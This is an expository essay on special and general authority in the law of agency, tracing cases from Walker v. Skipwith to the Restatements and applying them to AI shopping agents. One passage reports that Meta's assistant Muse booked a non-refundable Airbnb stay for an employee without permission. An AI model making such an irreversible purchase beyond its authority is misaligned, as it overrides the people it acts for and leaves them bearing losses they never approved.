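# Special and General Authority in the Law of Agency, and the Delegation of Purchases to AI Agents

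## Principals, agents and the sources of authority

The law of agency applies when one person deals with others through somebody else. A company can sign contracts only through people, a homeowner may sell through a broker, and a customer may send an assistant to the shop. Agency law determines when a deal made by the go-between leaves the person they act for owing the money or owning the goods, and who bears the loss when the go-between does something nobody asked for.

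In the United States, most of these rules come from court decisions. The standard summary is the *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and scholars. Courts rely on it, although it is not legislation. The institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* summarises a case in which the federal appeals court for the western states applied it as the federal common law of agency.

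Courts have long distinguished between an agent authorised to perform a single task and one who runs a continuing line of business. This distinction has helped them decide whether a principal must honour a purchase that the agent made against instructions. The same question now arises with AI systems that choose and pay for goods on behalf of people and firms.

### Three parties and three relations

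*Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency* (Kleinberger, 2011) sets out the classic definition of agency, in which one person or entity (the agent) undertakes, by mutual consent, to act on behalf of another (the principal) and subject to the principal's control. The consent may be informal or implied. Section 1.01 of the Restatement has the same elements and adds that the relationship is fiduciary, meaning that the agent owes the principal loyalty in everything connected with the task. The definition does not require payment, so a neighbour who buys milk as a favour can be an agent.

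Control helps distinguish an agent from a seller. A dealer who buys shoes and resells them to a customer at a markup is a seller, because the dealer acts on its own account. An assistant who buys the same shoes for the customer, on the customer's instructions, is an agent. Agency also requires the consent of both parties. The commercial label "AI agent" does not settle whether a computer program can consent.

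A purchase through an agent involves three relations: between principal and agent, between principal and seller, and between agent and seller. Under § 8.09 of the Restatement, the agent must act only within its actual authority and must comply with the principal's lawful instructions. An agent who ignores those instructions commits a breach even if the purchase turns out well. The contract of sale is between the principal and the seller. If the agent had authority and the seller knew for whom the agent was buying, the principal owes the price, the seller owes the goods, and the agent is ordinarily not a party to the contract.

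An agent and a seller usually have few obligations to each other, and those obligations matter mostly when something has gone wrong. A person who claims to buy for a principal implicitly promises the seller that they have the authority to do so. If they lack that authority and the principal owes nothing, the seller can sue them for breaking the promise.

### Two instructions, one narrow and one broad

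The rules can be tested on two instructions that a customer might give: "buy this pair of shoes for at most $100" and "keep the household supplied for at most $400 a month".

The shoe instruction covers one item and one purchase, and it ends once the agent has bought the shoes. The household instruction is broader. The agent has to judge what is running low, which brand will do, where to buy and how often, and the task continues until somebody ends it. Anyone who knows the $100 limit on the shoes can see that a $130 pair exceeds it, but checking a $60 grocery order against the monthly limit also requires knowing what the agent has already spent that month.

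Products on the market in late 2026 treat the two kinds of task differently. Amazon lets American customers tell its assistant, Alexa for Shopping, to buy a chosen item at a target price. When the item reaches that price, the assistant orders it with the default payment method without the customer present. For recurring household restocking, the same assistant only notifies the customer or fills the cart, and the customer checks out. Reorders by text message also wait for approval, according to Tom's Guide's *Amazon’s new text-to-shop feature arrives ahead of the holidays*. Most rivals stop before paying. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says every purchase needs a security check, in which the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then confirms with something like a fingerprint scan. Pre-approved buying within limits on spending, category or time is planned but not yet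 available, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. In October, Walmart announced profiles for outside AI agents, with approval of each purchase as the default. Customers would be able to set a spending limit instead, such as $50, $100 or $200, but Walmart may ask for approval even within the limit, according to Medianews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*. Meta's assistant Muse asked before completing purchases when Reuters gave it a $200 gift budget for the test in *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026). However, Infostart's *Ismét ügynökök figyelik minden lépésünket* (2026) reports that Muse booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay for a Meta employee without permission. AI agents still handle relatively small sums. The payment processor Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders from them between Black Friday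 and Cyber Monday, compared with $40 billion in total payments over the same days a year earlier, according to Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026).

### Actual authority

Actual authority comes from dealings between the principal and the agent. Under § 2.01 of the Restatement, an agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the agent to act that way, and that belief accords with what the principal has conveyed to the agent by words or conduct. Lawyers call what the principal conveys a "manifestation".

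Under this test, actual authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands the principal's words and conduct, not on the principal's unstated wishes or the agent's hopes. Suppose the customer meant $100 including sales tax but said only "at most $100". If the assistant reasonably took the figure to be the shelf price, a $98 pair that costs $106 with tax is within his actual authority. If she had always counted tax in earlier errands, his belief would be hard to defend.

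Open Casebook, a free online collection of legal teaching texts, gives an example in which the agent's belief does not come from the principal. An assistant reads a magazine article, buys the boss a $5 coffee because of it, and asks the seller to bill the boss. The assistant probably lacks actual authority, because the idea came from the magazine and not from the boss. One could reply that hiring someone as an administrative assistant is itself a manifestation that covers small errands like this. The reply has some force, and it shows how much authority a job title can convey.

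Actual authority may be express or implied. It is express when the principal tells the agent that it may do something, as when the customer tells her assistant to buy this pair for at most $100 and he buys it for $90. It is implied when the instruction reasonably includes something the principal did not state, as when the assistant also pays $5 for delivery, which the customer never mentioned, because the shop sells only by post.

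Section 2.02 sets the scope of implied authority. An agent may do what the principal's manifestations designate or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook illustrates the range with a car repair. Someone who asks a mechanic to fix the brakes need not authorise each turn of the wrench, but the request plainly does not cover a research laboratory for new braking technology. Ordering brake parts falls between these cases, and most people would probably say that the request includes it.

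The household instruction names no products, so the agent relies on implied authority for nearly every order and must interpret the word "supplied" each time. Detergent and bin bags clearly qualify. The monthly spending limit alone does not define the agent's authority. A $390 washing machine, bought when the old one fails, is within the limit, but the authority to buy it is doubtful because a reasonable agent would wonder whether replacing an appliance counts as keeping a household supplied, and would probably ask.

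Because the test applies at the moment of acting, actual authority can also end. A principal may revoke it at any time, and under § 3.10 the revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. Under § 3.09, actual authority also ends once circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer assent. An agent who knows that the family has left for a month should stop ordering fresh milk, even without being told to.

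### Apparent authority

Section 2.03 defines apparent authority as a power to affect the principal's legal relations with third parties. The power exists when a third party reasonably believes that the actor has authority and that belief is traceable to the principal's manifestations. English lawyers often call it ostensible authority. For example, a customer might introduce her assistant to a shoe shop as "the person who buys for me" but privately tell him to spend at most $100. If he orders a $130 pair and the shop reasonably believes he may buy it, she must pay.

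The most important requirement for apparent authority is that the third party's belief be traceable to the principal. If an assistant tells a shopkeeper he has never dealt with that his employer lets him spend what he likes, the shopkeeper may believe him, even reasonably, but the belief comes from the assistant alone. An agent cannot create apparent authority by its own statements alone. The principal must have contributed to the belief, for example by introducing the agent, giving him a job title that commonly includes buying, or habitually paying earlier bills without complaint.

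Section 2.03 covers an "agent or other actor", so a person whom the principal never appointed, or has dismissed, can hold apparent authority. Under § 3.11, the end of actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the actor has actual authority. A grocer who has filled a household buyer's orders for a year and has not heard of his dismissal can normally hold the principal to the next order. The principal's risk is greater under a continuing instruction, because repeated dealings give sellers a reason to believe that the buyer still has authority.

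Under a related rule, estoppel, a person can be liable to a seller without having made any manifestation. Section 2.05 applies if the person intentionally or carelessly caused the seller to believe that a purchase was on that person's account, or knew of the belief and took no reasonable steps to correct it. The seller must have had good reason for the belief and changed its position to its detriment because of it, for example by cutting leather for a custom pair.

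### Ratification

A principal may also accept a purchase after it is made, which is called ratification. Section 4.01(1) of the Restatement, quoted in the American Law Institute's summary of the western appeals court's case, defines it as the affirmance of a prior act done by another, which then has effect as if an agent with actual authority had done it. For instance, an assistant with a $100 limit pays $130 for shoes, and the customer sees the receipt and decides to keep them. DeMott, the Restatement's Reporter (lead drafter), writes in *Ratification* that the step is unilateral, requiring only the principal's assent, and that it takes effect from the time of the purchase. DeMott also considers the doctrine useful in practice and somewhat untidy in theory.

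A person or business can ratify an act only if whoever performed it was their agent or claimed to be. In the western appeals court's case, a marketing company had sent an advertising text message without permission, and the plaintiff argued that five other businesses had ratified it. The court refused to apply the doctrine because the marketing company had neither been their agent nor claimed to be.

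How much the principal must know is less settled than the definition suggests. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, requires a conscious and affirmative decision to approve, made with full knowledge of all relevant events. Under the Louisiana Civil Code's *Art. 1843. Ratification* (1984), a person tacitly ratifies an obligation by knowing of it and accepting its benefit. A customer who knows that her assistant bought shoes on her account, and wears them for a week without looking at the price, has arguably ratified the purchase under the Louisiana article. She probably has not ratified it under the Ninth Circuit instruction, because she doesn't know the price, which is the most important fact.

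Approval is harder to infer when the purchases are household supplies. A family may eat the groceries before anyone reads the statement, and eating them without knowing of an overspend is poor evidence of a decision to approve it. But if the customer reads a $430 statement every month and pays without comment, her agent may reasonably come to believe that she does not mind, and her conduct then enlarges his actual authority for the months ahead.

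### Permission and power

In ordinary speech, "authority" covers both an agent's permission, which is what the principal allows it to do, and its power, which is its ability to bind the principal to the seller. The law distinguishes the two. Actual authority gives the agent both, while apparent authority gives it only power, so a principal can owe money for a purchase she had forbidden. The shoe instruction, with its $100 limit, has four possible outcomes.

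| What happened | Permission at the time? | Must the customer pay the shop? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant buys the pair for $90 | Yes | Yes, through actual authority |
| He pays $130 at a shop where she had introduced him as her buyer and mentioned no limit | No | Yes, through apparent authority, if the shop's belief was reasonable |
| He agrees to pay $130 at a shop that knows of her only from him | No | No, unless she ratifies |
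| After that last purchase she sees the receipt and keeps the shoes | No | Yes, through ratification |

The main argument for letting an agent's power exceed the agent's permission is that the principal was better placed to prevent the trouble. The customer chose the assistant and could easily have told the shop about the limit, while the shop could not have heard her private instruction. The customer may reply that she gave a clear order and that the shop could have telephoned her. Which argument is stronger depends a good deal on the facts, including how unusual the purchase was and how easily the shop could have checked.

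When a forbidden purchase does bind the principal, she can claim from the assistant the loss caused by his breach of duty under § 8.09. That loss may be $30, or close to nothing if the shoes are worth their price to her. She can recover no more than he can pay.

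## What makes an agent special or general

Sellers have traditionally run a greater risk in dealing with a special agent than with a general one, because a special agent's principal is more likely to escape paying when the agent exceeds a limit. Courts have therefore often had to decide which kind the agent was. Textbook definitions settle the easy cases. In harder cases, judges have considered the number of acts, the number of transactions, whether the agent's service was continuous, or whether the agent's authority was limited, and these tests sometimes give different results.

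### The definitions

For much of the nineteenth century, American judges took their definitions of general and special agents from the English barrister William Paley. Judge Green quoted them for the Tennessee Supreme Court in *Walker v. Skipwith* (1838). Under these definitions, a principal appoints a general agent to handle "all his business of a particular kind", such as buying and selling certain goods, and a special agent to perform "one specific act, or certain specific acts only".

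A general agent need not run the principal's whole business. In *Butler v. Maples*, Justice Strong explained for the US Supreme Court that a man may have one general agent to buy cotton, another to buy wheat and another to buy horses, and may even have two for cotton, each in a different neighbourhood.

Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice whose treatise on agency appeared in 1839, made much the same distinction. He defined a special agent as one authorised to do a single act, and a general agent as one authorised to do all acts connected with a particular trade, business or employment. Story also recognised a universal agent, who may do everything that the principal could lawfully delegate, but he expected such agents to be very rare. Pollitt (1932) reported in *Special Agency* that courts and textbooks had for many years ignored even the possibility of a universal agent. Popular guides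 still use the term. USLegal gives the example of a soldier going overseas who authorises a relative to handle any business until the soldier returns.

Pollitt, a New Jersey lawyer, reviewed the reported cases while the American Law Institute was drafting its first Restatement, and quoted the definitions from draft §§ 13 and 14. The draft contrasted a single act or transaction with a class of acts, or the same act done repeatedly, under one authorisation. The published Restatements of 1933 and 1958 put both definitions in § 3 and worded them differently. There, a general agent conducts a series of transactions "involving a continuity of service", while a special agent conducts a single transaction, or a series without that continuity.

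The American Law Institute's catalogue page, *Agency*, says the 2006 Restatement completely supersedes the 1958 one. Section 2.01 of the 2006 Restatement defines actual authority without using the labels "special" or "general", but textbooks still teach them. CAUL OER Collective's *Agency* gives the example of a special agent who is a friend you ask to bid at a car auction up to a fixed sum, and Saylor Academy's *Relationships between Principal and Agent* describes every partner in a partnership as a general agent.

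### Counting acts

In 1932, the most common American test for a special agent was whether the agent was authorized to do a single act. Pollitt collected cases in which courts had treated people sent to borrow a horse, sell a farm, charter a tugboat or buy land at an auction as special agents. These are easy cases, and so is the customer's instruction to buy one pair of shoes.

But even a simple errand involves several acts. The assistant who buys the shoes must find a shop, place an order, pay and perhaps arrange delivery. In an 1888 New Jersey case on Pollitt's list, the agent's job was to find a purchaser, which could take any number of negotiations. The court still treated the agency as special because the negotiations were meant to produce one sale. The test makes sense only if one counts the results the principal wants, not the steps toward them.

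The amount of business an agent has already done also doesn't determine whether the agent is special or general. A new store manager, for example, is a general agent from the first day. An 1874 article in the *American Law Register*, also titled *Special Agency*, points out that someone appointed to do all of a principal's business in one line is a general agent at once, and that the first purchase binds the principal just as one made after years of service would.

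The same article borrows a harder example from Story. A factor is a merchant who sells goods that their owners entrust to him. If an owner uses a factor for only one sale, the factor is a special agent under the single-act test. Story nevertheless treated him as having a factor's ordinary general authority for that sale, because buyers know his trade and expect him to have the usual powers. This result is sensible, but it depends on what the buyer sees, not on the number of sales.

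### One transaction, many contracts

Some judges avoided the trouble with single acts by asking whether the agent's acts all belonged to a single transaction, but one transaction can contain many contracts.

In October 1924, two growers or dealers each shipped a carload of apples from Springdale, Arkansas, to Winchester, Tennessee. Neither knew of the other's shipment. One sent Eura Baggett to sell the fruit, and the other sent J. B. Wiseman. The cars arrived at about the same time and flooded the local market. After a week of poor sales, according to Baggett, the two men agreed that Wiseman would sell both loads with one helper and divide what was left after expenses. Baggett went home. Wiseman later denied making this agreement, but a jury believed Baggett and awarded the owners of his apples $100. Judge Smith (1928), writing for the Arkansas Supreme Court in *Wiseman v. Graham*, upheld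 the award.

Smith wrote that both men were special agents in the sense that their agency was limited to selling the apples. But they had dealt with whatever buyers they could find, and Wiseman said that his own employer's apples had taken four or five weeks to sell.

That label is hard to reconcile with the test in *Butler v. Maples*. Bridge & Co. had engaged Shepherd to buy cotton in and around Desha County, Arkansas, where he made the disputed purchase in November 1863. Strong held that Shepherd, who could buy from anyone he chose, was a general agent. Under his test, authority to buy one article by one contract, or several articles from a named person, is special, and authority to buy from anyone the agent chooses, or to make an indefinite number of purchases, is general. The apple sellers also chose whom to deal with, so on a literal reading of this test they were general agents too.

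The best way to reconcile the two cases is probably to ask whether the agent's work was bound to run out. Each man selling apples had one carload and nothing left to do once it was sold, while Shepherd had a department of a business to run. Smith did not give this reason, but it also fits an 1874 Kentucky case that Pollitt describes, in which the principal ordered 2,000 hogs in four deliveries. The court told the jury that the order made the buyer a special agent, so if he had already bought 2,000, the next purchase did not bind the principal.

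Large projects are harder to classify. Pollitt lists a 1910 case from Washington State in which the court treated authority to build a house as special. In an 1891 Alabama case, a woman's son designed an opera house for her and supervised its construction, and the court found evidence that he was her general agent. Both jobs had a definite end and required many contracts. Pollitt wondered whether an agent in charge of an "enterprise" is general and one in charge of a "transaction" special. That distinction fits both results reasonably well, but it doesn't help much in classifying other building projects.

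### Continuous service and the travelling salesman

The continuity test in the final Restatements avoids some of this counting. The apple sellers made a series of sales without continuing service, so they were special agents. Someone who buys steel for a factory week after week is a general agent, even if every order is for the same grade.

Travelling salesmen are a hard case for this test. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, many firms sent a salesman (a "drummer") round a territory to collect orders, which the firm then accepted or rejected. Such a drummer worked continuously, took part in many contracts under one appointment, and was often the firm's only representative for miles. Pollitt conceded that he had many of the characteristics of a general agent, but found that the overwhelming majority of courts had called such salesmen special agents. Courts mostly said the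 same of agents who solicited applications for life insurance.

Pollitt's explanation was that everyone knew how little salesmen could do. They could bring in offers but usually could not accept them. Courts refused to let salesmen pledge their samples for a loan, take goods instead of money, settle disputes or change the credit terms printed on the order form. A Colorado court warned in 1919 that if customers could presume a salesman had authority to do whatever he undertook, special agency would disappear.

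The exceptions mostly support this explanation. Courts were more willing to call a salesman a general agent when he could close the sale himself, as a Kentucky court did in 1901 with a man who sold pianos. In 1916, a Missouri court held that a railway's travelling freight agent was a general agent because the railway had sent him to get freight contracts from whomever he could, rather than to win a particular shipment. A Utah court went further in 1899. A wholesaler in Omaha apparently kept the right to reject its salesman's orders, but the majority still held that the salesman, who had promised a customer delivery within 12 days, was a general agent. The dissenting judge thought he was only a solicitor.

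One could also describe an ordinary drummer as a general agent for the narrow business of collecting offers. He would be general because his work is continuous, and his job would not include accepting orders or bartering. This account seems tidier, since it explains all the refusals without calling a man with a permanent job and a territory "special". Most judges did not adopt it, though, and in the older cases "special" often means "has very little power".

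### Whether a limit alone can make an agent special

If courts called salesmen special agents because their powers were small, perhaps any limit on a general agent's powers makes that agent special too. Judges disagreed about this more sharply than about any other test.

Pollitt found many decisions in which a restriction alone seemed to make an agent special. Courts classed agents as special because they could buy only for cash, only with money the principal had supplied, or only "number two oats". In a 1901 Illinois case, the president of an association engaged a man to manage a hotel and hire its staff. The manager's son claimed that his father had hired him as room clerk at $100 a month. The president had written that the post had always paid $75 and that he trusted the son would accept that. The court held that this letter limited the manager's authority over price and that his agency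 was therefore special. A hotel manager is a very good example of Paley's general agent, so the limit must have been what made the agency special. But in 1902 a Nebraska court held that a man who could buy grain only on "Baltimore terms" was a general agent. Pollitt asked whether a limit on quality differs from a limit on the terms of sale, but did not find an answer.

Two well-known cases support opposite conclusions. In *Mussey v. Beecher* (1849), Beecher had given William Pierce a written power to carry on a bookselling business and to buy books and stationery on Beecher's credit. A proviso barred Pierce from making purchases or incurring debts of more than $2,000 "at any one time". Mussey, who had seen the document, sold Pierce books on credit. The trial judge told the jury that Beecher would have to pay even if Pierce had already reached the limit, provided that Pierce had assured Mussey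 he had not and Mussey had no reason to doubt him.

Chief Justice Shaw and a majority of the Massachusetts court set aside the verdict for Mussey. Shaw admitted that some of the wording suggested a general agent, but held that the proviso controlled it and that the document as a whole authorized Pierce to buy on Beecher's credit only up to $2,000. Justice Wilde dissented. He agreed that Mussey had to find out whether the new sale would exceed the limit, but asked, "of whom was he to inquire?" Wilde reasoned that Mussey could not inspect Pierce's other debts, and that if he could not rely on Pierce's answer, no one could safely sell to Pierce on credit. Parsons described a decision on these facts in his treatise *The Law Of Contracts* and admitted some doubts about it.

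In *Walker v. Skipwith*, Lyle was an agent at a stagecoach office in Nashville. He took payment for carrying passengers, baggage and packages, and directed who and what should travel. The coach owner had privately told him never to send a package unless a passenger was looking after it. A customer gave Lyle a box, and the dispute over it reached the Tennessee Supreme Court, where the owner argued that the instruction made Lyle a special agent. Judge Green rejected the argument because Lyle handled the office's business generally, and a private order that the public had no way of knowing about did not change that.

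Pollitt thought the court in *Mussey* assumed that a dollar limit can turn a general agency into a special one, and suspected a non sequitur. But Shaw never called Pierce a special agent, and did not need to. Mussey knew about the $2,000 limit, while Lyle's customer did not know about the rule on packages, and this is enough to explain why Mussey's claim failed and the customer's succeeded. On this reading, Pierce was a general agent for the bookselling business, and that limit did not make him a special one.

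Strong's opinion in *Butler v. Maples* supports this view. Bridge & Co. had told Shepherd to pay no more than 30 cents a pound on average, but he agreed to pay 40 for the disputed cotton. Strong held that whether an agency is general or special is "wholly independent" of whether the principal has restricted how the agent may use it. This is more convincing than the hotel case, because almost every principal sets some limit, and if any limit made an agent special, there would be hardly any general agents. Parsons similarly observed that every agency is special so far as it is limited by place, time or the kind of work, and general so far as it covers whatever the job usually involves.

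Some limits do matter to classification, because they define when the job is over. An order for 2,000 hogs is such a limit, since the job ends once the hogs are bought. But under a ceiling of $2,000 on debts "at any one time", Pierce could pay off one supplier and buy from the next for as long as the power lasted. Pollitt called both "numerical limitations", which obscures this difference.

### Breadth of task and freedom of judgement

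A special agent may have unlimited authority within the one affair he handles, while a general agent may have private instructions that restrict everything he does. Much of the confusion between them comes from equating a narrow task with a lack of discretion, which Story objected to in a note that the Michigan court quoted in *Sorrel v. Brewster* (1850).

In the Michigan case, for example, Brewster, a fur buyer, wrote to Sorrel that an agent named Raitte would visit to buy Sorrel's furs, and that he hoped the two could make a bargain. He set no price or other condition in the letter. Raitte had one lot of furs to buy from one man, which is a special agency on almost any definition, but the terms were left to him. He didn't have enough money for all the furs, so he gave Sorrel a note acknowledging that Brewster owed the balance, and the court held Brewster liable for it. Baggett and Wiseman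 also had enough discretion to pool their employers' apples, although each had only a single carload to sell.

Messengers, who carry money or a document and decide nothing, are at the other extreme. Pollitt classed them all as special agents. The two questions are easiest to separate in a table.

| | Principal has fixed important terms | Most decisions left to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **One task** | Buying one pair of shoes for at most $100 | Raitte buying Sorrel's furs |
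| **A continuing class of business** | Lyle at the stagecoach office | A store manager with no special instructions |

A person can also fall into more than one of these categories. In *Scott v. McGrath* (1849), McGrath ran a stagecoach line and Gifford was his agent at Jefferson. McGrath authorised Gifford to sell a particular horse or exchange it for another suitable for pulling coaches. Gifford exchanged it for two small ponies that were plainly unfit for coaching, and paid $22.50 as the difference. Scott, who got the horse, claimed that Gifford had guaranteed its quality, and sued McGrath on the guarantee.

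The trial judge had treated Gifford's authority as general. Justice Mason, in *Scott v. McGrath*, disagreed and ordered a new trial. Mason took Gifford's regular work to be collecting fares, looking after passengers and running the coaches day to day. Gifford had never sold or traded a horse for McGrath before, so whatever general authority he had over the stage line, he was only a special agent in dealing with the horse. McGrath had set no conditions on a sale, so Gifford could have sold the horse with a guarantee, as sellers commonly did. But he could exchange it only for a horse fit for coaching, so he had no authority to exchange it for two ponies.

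Mason also discussed an old English illustration about a livery stable, a business that kept and hired out horses. If the owner tells a servant to sell a horse without guaranteeing it and the servant guarantees it anyway, the owner is liable. The owner is not liable if he sends a stranger to a fair with the same order and the stranger guarantees the horse. Mason thought this too broad. A servant whom the owner regularly allows to sell horses has general authority to sell them, but a stable hand who only feeds and cleans them does not have that authority merely because he works there. Whether an agent is general or special therefore depends on his authority for the kind of transaction in dispute, and long employment in some other job is weak evidence of that authority.

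### Powers of attorney and civil-law mandates

The most familiar written grant of authority is a power of attorney, a document in which a principal authorises somebody to act for them. That person is called an attorney-in-fact and need not be a lawyer. USLegal's example of a special agent is an attorney-in-fact appointed to sell a particular piece of land or a particular car.

Older courts often assumed that every power of attorney was special, because listing some powers implies that the principal has withheld the rest. Pollitt thought courts had somewhat outgrown this idea, since a document can grant wide powers as easily as narrow ones. But it persisted in a New Jersey case of 1932, in which an insurer's agent signed a bond for $21,881.31 although his power of attorney limited him to $15,000. The court reasoned that the words "Attorney in Fact" beside his signature showed that he was a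 special agent. Pollitt preferred the reasoning of New York's highest court, which had decided a similar case the other way.

General words can also grant less authority than they seem to. In an 1857 California case, an agent had power to supervise the principal's property, make contracts, settle debts and "generally to do all things that concern my interest in any way". The court held that this power was limited and special and did not allow the agent to sell land.

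French law has a similar written rule. In France, as in other civil-law countries, the mandate is the usual contract for appointing someone to act. Article 1987 of the French Civil Code distinguishes a special mandate, for one matter or certain matters only, from a general mandate, for all the principal's affairs. Under article 1155, in force since October 2016, a power defined in general terms covers only acts of conservation and administration, that is, preserving property and managing it in the ordinary way. A power that specifies particular acts covers those acts and any accessory acts. Article 1988 accordingly requires an express mandate for selling or mortgaging property.

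The French terms therefore do not correspond exactly to the English ones. A French general mandate, like Story's universal agency, covers all of the principal's affairs, but it authorizes only ordinary management unless the principal expressly grants more. An American general agent who buys only cotton might well hold a special mandate in France, because cotton is only one of the principal's affairs. German lawyers avoid some of this confusion by using separate terms for a power covering one transaction, a class of transactions, or everything.

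In Louisiana, whose private law has French and Spanish roots, article 2996 of the Civil Code requires a principal to expressly authorize an agent to "acquire" a thing, as well as to sell, mortgage or lease one. The principal need not describe the particular property. An instruction to buy groceries would satisfy this rule, but a bare instruction to "look after the house" might not cover buying a new washing machine.

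### Classifying three shopping instructions

The shoe instruction creates special authority under every test, because the authority ends with a single purchase. Removing the $100 limit would give the assistant more freedom over the price, but his authority would still be special.

On the better view, the household instruction creates a general authority because it covers a continuing class of purchases. A court that followed the Illinois hotel case could call the authority special because of the $400 monthly limit. But that limit, like Pierce's $2,000, restricts a continuing job without ending it.

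An instruction to "reorder the usual item whenever it runs out" is harder to classify. It has no end date and covers any number of purchases, so the authority is general under the continuity test in the published § 3. The draft that Pollitt quoted also expressly treated repeating the same act under one authorisation as general. The difficulty is that the agent chooses almost nothing if the item is, say, one brand of coffee, and some people think of special authority as authority with little discretion.

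Strong's test gives no clear answer if the customer adds "from the shop on the corner". Strong treats authority to make an indefinite number of purchases as general and authority to deal only with designated persons as special, and this instruction fits both descriptions. Continuity seems the better guide here. The customer has permanently handed over a small part of her shopping, and the corner shop will come to treat the agent as her regular buyer of coffee. That makes the authority general, though very narrow. It also gives the agent more discretion than it appears to, because the customer has fixed the brand but not the price, and the agent must still decide what to do if the usual bag doubles in price or the maker shrinks it.

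The answer changes if the agent has to ask for approval before each order, as Amazon's assistant does when customers reorder by text message. The standing instruction then only determines when the agent asks, and each approval gives the agent a new special authority to buy one bag of coffee.

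## When a special agent exceeds a limit

Under the traditional rule, a principal does not have to honour a contract that a special agent made outside its authority, even if the seller did not know about the limit. Pollitt considered restriction the most basic feature of special agency, and most of the judges whose decisions he collected enforced restrictions strictly. If a customer sends her assistant to buy one pair of shoes for at most $100 and he agrees to pay $140, the shop will usually bear the loss.

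### The traditional rule

A special agent must "strictly pursue" the authority given, which means making the exact contract that the principal authorised. An Arkansas court held in 1847 that authority to sign a promissory note did not extend to signing a bond. On this view, an assistant who brings back a similar pair of shoes for $80 has exceeded his authority, even though he saved $20.

Good intentions do not excuse an agent who departs from instructions either. In an 1819 Connecticut case, a shipowner's agent in Bermuda sold a cargo and took bills of exchange, which are written orders to pay money. The owner told him to keep the bills at the owner's disposal. Meaning to help the owner, the agent instead spent them on flour and shipped it to a man in Barbados who died insolvent. The court ruled against the agent.

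Sellers deal with a special agent at their own risk ("at their peril" in the cases). A seller who wants to know the extent of the agent's authority must ask the principal, because the agent's own answer does not count. If the seller does not ask, courts treat the seller as knowing whatever the principal would have replied. *American Southern Trust Co. v. McKee*, a 1927 Arkansas decision, allows an exception for a seller who already knows of acts or declarations by the principal that settle the agent's authority.

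Because the seller has to ask, the principal has no duty to warn anyone. In an 1858 Vermont case, a man with limited authority to trade a horse disposed of it improperly. The owner heard about the deal and kept quiet. The court held that the owner had no duty to seek out the buyer, and that silence alone did not ordinarily ratify the deal. Silence is riskier today if the seller has not yet acted, because of the estoppel rule in § 2.05 of the 2006 Restatement.

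Some courts have stated the duty to ask as though it covered every agent. In a decision reproduced by Leagle, a New York court repeated that anyone who deals with an agent "does so at his peril". Pollitt thought this went too far for general agents, whose hidden limits usually do not affect sellers.

### Limits of price, quantity, number and time

Six cases decided between 1864 and 1932 concern agents who missed a number.

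| Subject | What the principal allowed | What the agent did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property at auction | Bids up to $12,000 | Bid $14,100 | Buyer not liable |
| Horse | Sale for at least $100 | Sold it for $85 with bridle and saddle | Owner not bound |
| Mining shares | Purchase of 500 | Bought 100 | Buyer not liable |
| Hogs | Purchase of 1,000 or 2,000 | Allegedly bought 1,000 more after reaching the limit | New trial |
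| Goods on credit | Purchase for $50 | Bought $27 worth, then $51.25 worth | Father won the first appeal; later, new trial |
| Surety bond | Bonds up to $15,000 | Signed one for $21,881.31 | Insurer not liable |

In *Hoffman v. Marano* (1918), Judge Kephart described how a man who understood very little English went to an auction in Philadelphia to buy a property. Kolsky, a real estate broker he met there, offered to bid for him. Kolsky later urged him not to lose the property "for another hundred", but did not tell him the last bid. The buyer learned the price when he was about to sign the clerk's book, and refused at once. The property immediately went back up for sale, and the seller sued him for the difference between the two bids.

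The seller lost. Kephart accepted that a special agent has whatever powers are indispensable to the task, but bidding $2,100 over the limit was not one of them. He quoted Story's explanation that a principal who has not misled the other party should not have to pay for what the agent adds. The duty to inquire fits the facts less well, because a seller can hardly stop an auction to question every bidder. Kephart's stronger point was that a seller who deals with an agent without knowing of any principal has given credit only to the agent.

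In the horse case, *Pedigo v. Day*, the minimum price was $100. Pollitt reports that the Kentucky court treated this minimum as part of the authority to sell, so the owner did not have to accept $85. Adding a bridle and saddle made the bargain worse for the owner, but the sale would not have been binding even without them.

An agent can also exceed its authority by buying too little. In *Olyphant v. McNair*, McNair had allegedly told Mackay to buy 500 mining shares, but Mackay bought 100. Justice Clerke held that an order for a specific amount does not authorise a smaller purchase, because 500 shares may offer enough profit to justify the risk while 100 do not. He compared the case with one in which an agent had bought $500 worth of mulberry trees instead of $600 worth. He would have allowed a smaller purchase if McNair had given Mackay discretion over the amount. By contrast, an AI assistant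 told to spend "at most $100" on a pair of shoes may pay $90, because the instruction sets only a ceiling.

Clerke's rule is awkward when an agent has to fill an order from several sellers. Pollitt quotes an older treatise by Livermore, who imagined an agent with orders to buy 50 bank shares. The agent buys 30 from a seller who has no more, intending to buy the other 20 elsewhere, but cannot find them. Livermore thought the principal must still take the 30. This seems the better answer when several sellers would normally be needed, since the first seller cannot know whether the agent will complete the order.

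The hog case depended on both the number of hogs and the kind of agency. Hamilton had given Bell, a livestock broker, written permission to buy "one or two thousand hogs" at $5 per hundred pounds, with the last delivery due by 1 November 1873. Offutt claimed to have sold Bell 1,000 hogs at $4.90, for delivery between 1 and 10 November. Hamilton said that Bell had already bought more than the letter allowed. Bell refused the hogs, and Offutt sued both men for $3,414.89.

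In *Bell v. Offutt*, Judge Cofer let the judgment against Bell stand but reversed the one in Hamilton's favour, because the trial judge had told the jury that the letter made Bell a special agent. Cofer agreed that if the letter was Bell's only authority, Bell could not bind Hamilton to more hogs than it allowed, just as a broker told to buy ten bonds cannot bind a customer to twenty. But Hamilton had employed Bell in the same business before, and Bell testified that he had general authority, so the jury had to decide whether he did.

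Offutt's delivery dates also ran past the last date in the letter, although Cofer did not rely on this. Breaking a time limit can be decisive on its own. The textbook *Special Authority Is The Power Given To Do A Single Act* describes an agent who held a sale on five days' notice, less than the power required, so the sale did not bind the principal.

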